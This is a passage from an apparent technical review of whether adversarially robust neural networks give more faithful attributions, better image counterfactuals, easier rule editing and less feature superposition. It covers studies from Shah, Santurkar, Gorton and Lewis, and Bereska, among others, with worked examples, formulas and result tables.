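Those four coordinates also make the classifier easy to attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower each of the five coordinates by 0.35. This changes S from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. Most of the drop in S comes from the four coordinates that contributed nothing to the original prediction. Adversarial training penalises this weakness, which probably explains why it reduces leakage.

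Shah and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads to a classifier of the following form, up to a constant factor:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\max(0,\,3x_i-1)-\max(0,\,-3x_i-1)\Big]$$

A coordinate now has an effect only if it is above 1/3 or below −1/3. In the example, the gradient is 3 for the third coordinate and zero for all the others, which is the right attribution. Under the same attack, the third coordinate falls to 0.65 and contributes 3 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.95. The other four fall to −0.35 and subtract 0.05 each. The total is 0.75, so the answer is still correct.

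Shah and colleagues found the same behavior in trained networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 units. Both the standard and the robust networks classified every test input correctly. The standard network's gradients gave equal weight to all five coordinates that can carry the signal, while the robust network's gradients highlighted the one that did.

They also proved a more general result for standard networks, with blocks of several values instead of single coordinates and a little added noise. In the limit of infinite width, there is a max-margin classifier (one whose worst score is as far as possible on the correct side) whose gradient is equally large in every block that can carry the signal and zero in the rest. Earlier work had shown that if training converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier.

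The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer and requires very little noise. The formula above for robust networks is a conjecture, meant for ℓ∞ budgets close to 0.5. With ten coordinates it can't be exactly right, because a perturbation of 0.45 is enough to make the classifier it defines fail. Raising the threshold from 1/3 to the size of the budget would fix this and keep the gradient on the correct coordinate, so the conclusion about attributions may still hold.

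### Why robust gradients follow the data

The ten-coordinate example explains why a robust network's gradient might avoid irrelevant places, but not why changing a photograph along that gradient produces realistic features, such as fur, instead of noise. Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) starts from the idea that realistic images form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the surface turns one realistic image into another, while moving off it adds something like static. Let g be the gradient of a class score at an image x, and P the projection onto the directions along the surface.

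Now add a little Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each input value. The score changes by about ⟨g, u⟩, where u is the noise, and the average square of this change is σ²‖g‖². If only the part of the noise that points off the surface is added, the average square is σ²‖(I − P)g‖². The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\lVert (I-P)g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

This is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. So, for small noise, a network is relatively insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

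Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in all directions, whether along the manifold or off it. But the network must still separate the classes, so it needs some sensitivity in the directions in which real images of different classes differ. Sensitivity should therefore remain mainly in those directions. Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern in adversarially trained networks and in networks made robust by other methods. Networks with more off-manifold robustness also tended to have gradients more like those of generative models, which learn what realistic images look like. However, they identified a regime of "excessive robustness", which suggests that training against larger perturbations is not always better.

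Srinivas and colleagues connect this account to fidelity by proving that an ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of every class, has gradients only on the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the label. If robust networks come closer to this ideal, their gradients should highlight the object and ignore the background. The argument works best when the background is independent of the label. They acknowledge that with many varied classes, the background often carries information too, and the whole image may count as signal. They also hypothesize, but do not prove, that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie on the signal.

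If this explanation is right, other ways of making networks robust should have the same effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, had already found this for randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

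Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and changed photographs by gradient ascent towards a chosen class, within an ℓ2 distance of 40. The results looked like the chosen class, as they do with adversarially trained networks. More noise tended to produce one coherent object rather than scattered parts. They judged the images by eye, so they could not say how close the resemblance was. Theoretical work in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) found that training with Gaussian noise contains a term that encourages gradient alignment, which fits their result.

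Smoothing also shows how a map can become cleaner without becoming more faithful to the network it is meant to explain. The gradient of the smoothed classifier is the average of the original network's gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad, a popular attribution method, computes the same average for standard networks. Its maps often look sharper, but they describe the smoothed classifier, which may make different predictions from the original network.

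### Do clear gradients make a network robust?

In a linear classifier, robustness and alignment are the same quantity, so increasing either one increases the other. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether increasing alignment also increases robustness in deep networks. They trained classifiers with an objective that rewards perceptually aligned gradients. These networks were significantly more robust to adversarial attacks across several datasets and architectures, and robustness increased with alignment. Adding the objective to adversarial training made the networks even more robust.

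Alignment may not be the whole cause, because an objective that shapes gradients can also shrink them. Etmann and colleagues had pointed out this difficulty for one possible penalty:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2-\langle x,\nabla f(x)\rangle^2$$

The misalignment term is zero when the gradient lines up with the image, but it also falls whenever the gradient gets smaller. Small gradients make a network harder to attack regardless of their direction, so to show that alignment itself helps, researchers would have to compare networks whose gradients are equally large but differ in direction.

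Ganz and colleagues measured alignment and robustness. Even a strong link between the two in both directions would not show whether attributions are faithful, because neither measurement tests whether a prediction depends on the highest-ranked pixels.

### Better ratings, smaller gains in fidelity

The most recent direct comparison found only modest improvements in fidelity. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained standard and robust convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. They tested plain gradients and integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real image and multiply that average by the difference between the two images.

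The fidelity scores come from ROAD, a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the network's accuracy falls, without training a new network. Higher scores mean greater fidelity. The test used only images that every network had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Plain gradient: standard | Plain gradient: robust | Integrated gradients: standard | Integrated gradients: robust |
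|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Integrated gradients improved noticeably on two datasets, but plain gradients improved only slightly, and only on CIFAR-10. The ImageNette result may understate the effect of robustness, because that network classified just 12.2% of attacked images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

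These gains look much smaller than those in Shah and colleagues' tests, which could be because the measures differ. DiffROAR scores a ranking by how well it finds pixels that help a new network, while ROAD scores depend on the network under test. If robust gradients are especially good at locating objects, they would do well on DiffROAR even when the robust network relies on something else. But the two studies also used different networks and budgets, so the choice of measure may not be the main reason.

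ROAD scores are also hard to compare between networks, because removing pixels may affect a robust network differently from a standard one, whichever pixels are removed. Subtracting the score of a random pixel ranking on the same network would help separate this effect from the quality of the map. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) raises a similar concern about tests of attribution stability. These tests compare the maps of similar inputs, but the inputs are selected with methods borrowed from adversarial robustness, so the results partly reflect how robust the model is.

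In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training changed the appearance of attribution maps more clearly than their fidelity. Plain gradients became concentrated on fewer pixels, especially on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But they became less stable on all three datasets by a measure that compares changes in the attribution map with changes in the network's output. Blurring the network's early feature maps during adversarial training recovered some of this stability.

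The researchers then showed plain gradient maps for 20 Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students did not know which network had produced each map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification.

| Rating | Standard | Robust | Robust with blurring |
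|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point, although it hardly changed the fidelity of plain gradients on the same two datasets. The students also trusted the adversarially trained networks more, even though those networks misclassified about 20% of unaltered test images, compared with about 10% for the standard ones.

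## Can concepts be edited more easily with a robust model?

Concept editing can mean changing a concept in an image by following a network's gradients, for example to give a dog stripes. It can also mean changing the network's own rules for using a concept, for example so that it recognises cars on snowy roads. Robust networks are clearly better at guiding changes to images. It is still unknown whether their rules are also easier to change, because the main studies of rule editing did not test this.

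### Adding stripes to a photograph

Engstrom and colleagues edited photographs with the same gradient ascent they used for feature visualisation, but stopped it early:

1. Choose an entry i of the representation R(x) whose visualisations show the wanted feature, such as stripes.
2. Start from a photograph and take one step of gradient ascent on R(x)ᵢ.
3. Stop as soon as R(x)ᵢ is larger than every other entry of R(x). Otherwise, take another step.

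The result is the same photograph with stripes added. Engstrom and colleagues picked the stripes entry by hand, but an entry they picked at random also worked, adding red limbs. As with their visualisations, they offer only example pictures as evidence, without scores or ratings.

With a standard network, the same ascent stops before the image visibly changes. As in feature visualisation, many imperceptible changes add up to a large rise in R(x)ᵢ, so it soon becomes the largest entry, which ends the ascent. In a robust network, R(x)ᵢ responds much less to such changes, so it usually becomes the largest entry only after the image has visibly changed.

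### Painting and generating with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this procedure into a set of image tools, with one robust ResNet-50 for each dataset. To paint a feature onto part of a photograph x, the user marks the region with a mask m, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Gradient ascent then searches for

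$$\arg\max_{x'}\; R(x')_i-\lambda\,\lVert (x-x')\odot(1-m)\rVert$$

The first term adds the feature, the second penalises changes outside the region, and λ sets the balance between them. Examples include adding grass or sky to chosen parts of a picture.

Their other tools raise a class score instead of a single entry. To generate a new image, they sampled a blurry starting image with roughly the colours and layout typical of the class, then changed it to raise the class score while staying within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the start (30 on CIFAR-10). The table compares the results with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time.

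| Dataset and measure | Real images | BigGAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inception Score (higher is better) | 11.2 | 9.22 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet, Inception Score (higher is better) | 331.9 | 233.1 | 259.0 |
| ImageNet, Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | not given | 7.4 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier scored better on the Inception Score but much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier recognises the generated images confidently and they cover many classes. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so they probably inflate the standard classifier's confidence. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so it is the better guide to realism here.

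The gain was also small on a task with a known right answer. Photographs were shrunk eightfold, restored with the robust classifier, and compared with the originals. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was 21.53, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images, which means the squared error was about 5% lower.

These tools can only change features that the classifier has learned. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a network against ℓ∞ perturbations to tell horses from zebras, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses did not work properly. A network trained on the same photographs against ℓ2 perturbations gave sensible results. Robustness therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the score for "horse" will change the animal itself. Santurkar and colleagues note that generative methods can have the same problem.

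### Which change would alter the decision?

A counterfactual image shows how a photograph would have to look for a classifier to choose a different class. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, defined it for an image x, a target class t and a budget ε as

$$x^{(t)}=\arg\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\;p_t(z)$$

where pₜ(z) is the probability that the classifier gives to class t, and z must be a valid image. A targeted attack solves the same problem, so the answer is informative only if visible features of class t appear. In their example with a standard network, confidence in each target class immediately became very high, but the image gained only high-frequency noise.

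Adversarial training largely fixes this, but it leaves networks overconfident about images that belong to none of their classes. A counterfactual that starts from such an image can reach high confidence before any class features appear. Augustin and colleagues therefore also trained the network to give every class equal probability on unrelated images, even under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.25, this lowered the average top confidence on unrelated images from 55.2% to 33.9%. Accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 94.0% for adversarial training alone and 96.2% for standard training.

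Another difficulty is that counterfactuals often alter the background as well as the object. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, addressed it by measuring changes with the ℓ1.5 norm, which favours changes to fewer pixels:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_{1.5}=\Big(\sum_j|\delta_j|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5}$$

Changing one value by 1 has an ℓ2 length of 1, and so does changing 100 values by 0.1 each. Under the ℓ1.5 norm, the first change still has length 1 but the second has length 2.15, so a limit on ℓ1.5 length restricts thinly spread changes more. The images Boreiko and colleagues produced under this norm had subtler changes that were specific to the target class. They also used the images to reveal spurious features that ImageNet classifiers had learned.

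### Robust classifiers as guides for diffusion models

Later work combined classifiers with diffusion models, which produce realistic images by starting from noise and gradually removing it. The method in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko et al., 2022) adds noise to a photograph, stopping halfway to pure noise. It then removes the noise in steps that also raise the probability of the target class and keep the result close to the original.

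The diffusion model did not make a standard classifier's gradients useful. When a standard Swin transformer guided the edits, the images hardly changed. In one case, the classifier became 99% confident that a ladybird was a weevil without any meaningful change to the picture.

To explain such a classifier, Augustin and colleagues borrowed gradients from a robust ResNet-50. Let v be the standard classifier's gradient, and let w⊥ be the part of the robust network's gradient at right angles to v. If the two gradients are more than an angle α apart, the guide follows the direction

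$$u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}$$

If α is below 90°, a small step along u still raises the standard classifier's confidence. The resulting images were more realistic, as measured by FID, than those from Boreiko and colleagues' method or an earlier diffusion editor. Participants in a user study also found the images' features more meaningful. But the study compared whole methods, so it did not isolate the effect of robustness.

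Using the robust network's gradient also makes the pictures harder to interpret. With α = 60°, for example, the standard classifier's gradient has a weight of 0.5 and the robust network's has a weight of 0.87. The standard part could raise the classifier's confidence without visibly changing the picture, while the robust part produces the visible features. The picture would then show what the robust network associates with the class, which may differ from what the standard classifier relies on.

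*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compared a standard and a robust classifier more directly. It used each to guide image generation from the same random seeds and class labels, and the robust one gave better images. High robustness may not be necessary, though. *MAGIC* (2022) edited images within a mask using a classifier trained with a small perturbation budget, which kept the classifier's accuracy high.

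Much of this evidence still depends on people looking at a few pictures. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) found that evaluation procedures varied widely and often relied on inspecting individual examples or running small user studies. A single edited picture also shows only one of the changes that might have altered the decision, and *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that several leading methods can produce varied counterfactuals for an image only if they are rerun with different random seeds.

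### Is a robust classifier still a good image editor?

Someone who only wants to edit a photograph now has little reason to use a robust classifier. In 2019, BigGAN's images were already far more realistic by FID than a robust classifier's, and diffusion models have since overtaken GANs. Many current editors also accept written instructions, whereas a user of Engstrom and colleagues' method must first find an entry in the representation that stands for a concept such as stripes.

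A robust classifier is more useful than a generative model for finding out what the classifier has learned. Augustin, Meinke and Hein avoided generative models because they wanted the classifier alone to determine which changes were meaningful. A generative model makes the edit look better, but it also adds its own information about what images look like. Engstrom and colleagues made the same objection to regularised feature visualisations.

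Newer work has better ways to measure whether an edit changes only one thing. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) makes counterfactuals with a diffusion-based autoencoder, a model that compresses images and reconstructs them. It then passes the original and edited images through a separate encoder with d outputs and scores the difference Δ between the two sets of outputs:

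$$\frac{\sqrt d-\lVert\Delta\rVert_1/\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The score is 1 if only one output changes and 0 if all of them change equally. It could also test how well a robust network adds stripes without changing other concepts, although a single output may not correspond to a single concept.

### Rewriting a classifier's rules

To change how a classifier uses a concept, engineers usually collect new images and train it further. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the weights of one layer directly. This method could be used, for example, on a network that recognises cars but fails when their wheels are wooden.

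1. Take a photograph of a car and make a copy in which the wheels look wooden.
2. Record the chosen layer's input at the wheels in the edited copy. Call these activations the keys, k*.
3. Record the same layer's output at the wheels in the original photograph. Call these the values, v*.
4. Adjust the layer's weights so that k* produces v*.

Later layers then receive roughly the same signal from a wooden wheel as from an ordinary one. To limit side effects, the new weights W′ must have the form

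$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

Here d is the main direction of the keys k*, C describes how keys vary in general, and the optimisation chooses the vector Λ. In a linear layer, the edit changes the output for any key k by Λ(dᵀC⁻¹k). For keys unrelated to wooden wheels, dᵀC⁻¹k should be small, so the layer's output should barely change.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the method on vehicles in snow. They edited a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, using one photograph of a police van in which they had replaced the road with snow. The network then made fewer mistakes on real photographs of several other vehicles on snowy roads, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same example did not help. The edit had small side effects, lowering accuracy on 246 ImageNet test images containing snow from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images.

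They also fixed a weakness in CLIP, which labelled household objects as iPods when someone attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to them. One edit, which made the network treat the word as a blank area, removed all of these errors in their test photographs of six kinds of object. In larger tests with artificial changes to images, editing with three examples from one class often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

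These experiments used standard VGG and ResNet classifiers and CLIP, with no adversarially trained networks, so they can't show whether robustness makes rules easier to edit. They do show that robustness isn't necessary for editing. An edit made with a police van also helped with other vehicles, so the standard network probably already represented snow similarly across classes. A standard network may represent a concept well enough to edit even when gradient ascent fails to draw it.

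### Making decisions depend on fewer features

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made rules easier to inspect by reducing the number of features behind each decision. They froze the representation and trained a new last layer with weights β, adding this penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big]$$

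The ℓ1 term sets many weights to exactly zero. For each network, they took the layers whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best and chose the one with the fewest features.

They compared standard and robust ResNet-50s, but only on accuracy. The table shows the new layers' accuracy with all their features, with only the ten highest-weighted features per class, and with only the remaining features. Places-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene.

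| Network | All features | Top ten | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, robust | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| Places-10, standard | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Places-10, robust | 77.80 | 76.60 | 40.20 |

On ImageNet, ten features per class preserved 97% of the standard network's accuracy but only 76% of the robust network's. A person who examined only the top ten would therefore miss more of the robust network's rules than of the standard network's. The two networks also differ in overall accuracy, so robustness may not be the direct cause of this gap. On Places-10, ten features preserved nearly all of both networks' accuracy.

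Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a network's behaviour from its features. Crowd workers saw visualisations of five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. They chose which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

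Both layers used the same robust representation, so the improvement came from sparsity. Robust features that are easy to visualise barely helped people predict the network's decisions when the last layer was the ordinary one. Wong and colleagues used a robust network for this test because visualisations of standard networks are often hard to interpret. They did not repeat the test with a standard network.

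The sparse layer also made some mistakes easy to correct. In the robust network, setting a single feature to zero reversed 26% of the wrong predictions. Workers who did not know the labels said the responsible feature matched the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. For a standard network, Wong and colleagues showed workers photographs instead of visualisations, and they still found spurious patterns. One of these patterns was water, and pasting it into photographs of other things made the network with the sparse layer predict "snorkel".

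The evidence therefore supports the claim that robust models make it easier to edit images, but not that they make it easier to edit a model's own rules. A fair test would apply Santurkar and colleagues' edits to standard and robust versions of the same network, using the same examples. It would then compare how many errors each edit corrected in other classes and how much it reduced accuracy elsewhere.

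## Do robust networks hold fewer features, and are their circuits simpler?

Robust networks guide image edits better than standard ones, and their units are easier to visualize. Both benefits might arise because adversarial training makes a network represent fewer features. Fewer features should overlap less inside the network, which could make it both harder to attack and easier to understand. Experiments on small artificial networks support this idea, but results from larger networks are mixed.

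### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three features, such as fur, wheels and water. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120° apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\quad w_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad w_3=\big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

If the features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's activation is h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃. A later layer can read the strength of fur by projecting h onto w₁:

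$$\langle w_1,h\rangle=a_1-\tfrac12a_2-\tfrac12a_3$$

The last two terms are interference from wheels and water. If only fur is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, then gives exactly the right answer. If fur and wheels are both present with strength 1, their readings are both only ½. This arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning they are rarely present together.

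Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

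An attacker can exploit the interference. Suppose only fur is present, with strength 1, and the attacker can change the three strengths by a total ℓ2 length of 0.3. Lowering fur by 0.3 reduces its reading to 0.7. Lowering fur by 0.245 and raising wheels and water by 0.122 each has the same ℓ2 length, but reduces the reading to 0.63. If k directions of length 1 are spread evenly over n dimensions, the best attack moves a reading √(k/n) times as far as it could without interference. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is about 2.2 times.

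### Does more superposition make a network easier to attack?

Elhage and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that it does. In their networks, a matrix W compresses the features and its transpose helps to reconstruct them. The measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension,

$$\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{n}$$

where the numerator is the sum of all the squared weights. Each represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so it adds about 1 to the numerator.

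Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. They then used a more conventional gradient attack on 30 networks, controlling superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 100% of inputs down to 10%. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for an unexplained dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

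Varying the data this way changes the number of features a network represents as well as its superposition, and a network with more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more of them to manipulate. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that the test inputs differ between networks, though they argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it.

The measure also depends on the scale of the weights. In an ordinary ReLU classifier without bias terms, doubling the weights in a layer quadruples the measure but leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the measure cannot be used on real classifiers. The toy networks avoid this problem because they compress and reconstruct with the same matrix, and doubling it would ruin the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also defined a scale-independent measure for individual features, which broadly agreed with the simpler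 one.

Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks can be more robust than shallow, wide ones. This may be evidence against superposition as the cause of vulnerability, because if narrow layers have to pack information more densely, they should have more superposition and be less robust. However, a deep network spreads its features over more layers, so each layer may not need to hold as many. The result is hard to interpret without a measurement of superposition in those networks.

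### Attacks that follow the overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested more directly whether attacks use the overlap between features. They treated each class as a feature, because the last layer's weights for a class, w_c, give its direction exactly. In a linear network whose first layer has weights W_e, the most efficient way to turn class s into class t is the perturbation

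$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

An attacker should therefore also change the evidence for unrelated classes, depending on how much their directions overlap with w_t − w_s.

In artificial tasks, attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with zero for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. This suggests that the overlap matters, not just the number of features.

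The overlap also explained when attacks carry over from one network to another. Only 5% of attacks made for one network fooled another when the data allowed networks to arrange their features differently, but 98% did when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the last one. On CIFAR-10, they correlated the predicted effect of each attack on the other classes with its actual effect. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but 0.16 when they shared ten. Most CIFAR-10 classifiers have many more than ten dimensions, so overlap between classes probably explains little of their vulnerability. Networks trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, are an exception. As this penalty reduced the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from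 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. They did not study how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

In toy networks, robust models had fewer features per dimension than standard ones at a given sparsity. Gorton and Lewis found this by training new networks on equal parts ordinary and attacked inputs. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard one. Robust networks were often even harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

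Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activation h from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}z$$

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and z gives the strengths. Training minimises

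$$\lVert h-h'\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths.

Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders of this second type on ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether they were allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, because overlapping features are harder to separate, and said they could think of no other explanation.

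A robust network ignores a lot of fine detail, so another possible explanation is that its activations vary in fewer directions. That would make them easier for any method to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped as much as before. It is also unclear which network they analysed, because the reported layer widths (256 to 2,048) are those of a ResNet-50, while a ResNet-18's last layer has 512 channels.

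Attacking images provided further evidence of interference. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by nudging many overlapping features. But the autoencoder may also use many features for any unfamiliar activation, whether or not an attack caused it.

### Which features does a robust network drop?

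In the single-author preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. At four sparsity levels from 78% to 90%, robust networks dropped more features than standard ones, with a feature counted as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01.

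To find out which features disappeared, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. He called the strong ones robust and the faint ones non-robust. At every level of sparsity, the robust network dropped exactly the 70 faint features. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept all 100.

The match is perfect, but the experiment's design nearly guarantees it. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At 90% sparsity, the budget is about 0.9, while a faint feature has a strength of about 0.19 when present. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any faint feature with about a fifth of the budget. Dropping a faint feature also reduces the network's accuracy very little, since the square of its strength is about 0.04.

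Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates non-robust features in image classification, where such a feature may be faint but very useful for predicting the label, so dropping it would make predictions worse. Still, the experiment shows that the two ideas are compatible, since a network can reduce superposition by giving up the features that Ilyas and colleagues would call non-robust.

### Networks that gain features

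If adversarial training always removed features, robust networks should have fewer of them in every setting. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that they don't. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder and computed the share pᵢ of the total activation that belonged to feature i. The number of effective features is then

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

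Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks, where the correct values are known, the measure correlated with them at 0.94.

In a comparison of standard and robust networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features when there were only two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even on ten-class tasks.

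Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect of adversarial training on the number of features depends on a network's spare capacity. A large network with an easy task can add features that help it resist attacks, while a small network with a hard task loses features. A few results do not fit this pattern. In some cases, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

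In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effect also varied between layers. The early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest ones gained up to four times as many. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

These results and the reduction that Gorton and Lewis reported in ResNet-18 could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it leaves a small network much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10 does. The measures also differed, as Gorton and Lewis used the autoencoder's error, while Bereska and colleagues used the spread of its activity. F rises if a network uses the same features more evenly, so a higher value does not prove that the network has learned new ones. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way.

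Even with these doubts, the results make it unlikely that robust networks seem easier to interpret because they have fewer features. Engstrom and colleagues visualised recognisable features in the penultimate layer, and the CIFAR-10 network gained features in its deepest layers. Robust networks may have replaced patterns that people can't recognise with a larger number of recognisable ones. Bereska and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test how well people understood the features. In the earlier tests with photographs, people found the units of a robust network no easier to understand than those of a standard one.

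### Features in a robust language model

The most detailed comparison of robust and standard networks' internal workings uses a language model instead of an image classifier. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, another single-author preprint, Elimadi (2026) further trained copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. One copy received standard training and the others adversarial training.

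An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so the adversarial training perturbed the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. In the main robust model, each perturbation could be up to 10% of the average length of those vectors, and the attacked text counted for half of the loss. After training, attacks raised this model's loss by 0.36 and the standard model's by 1.64.

Both models had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The standard model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.6% of the time, and the robust model did so 99.4% of the time. Their accuracy was almost the same, so a difference in their internal workings is unlikely to come from one model being worse at the task.

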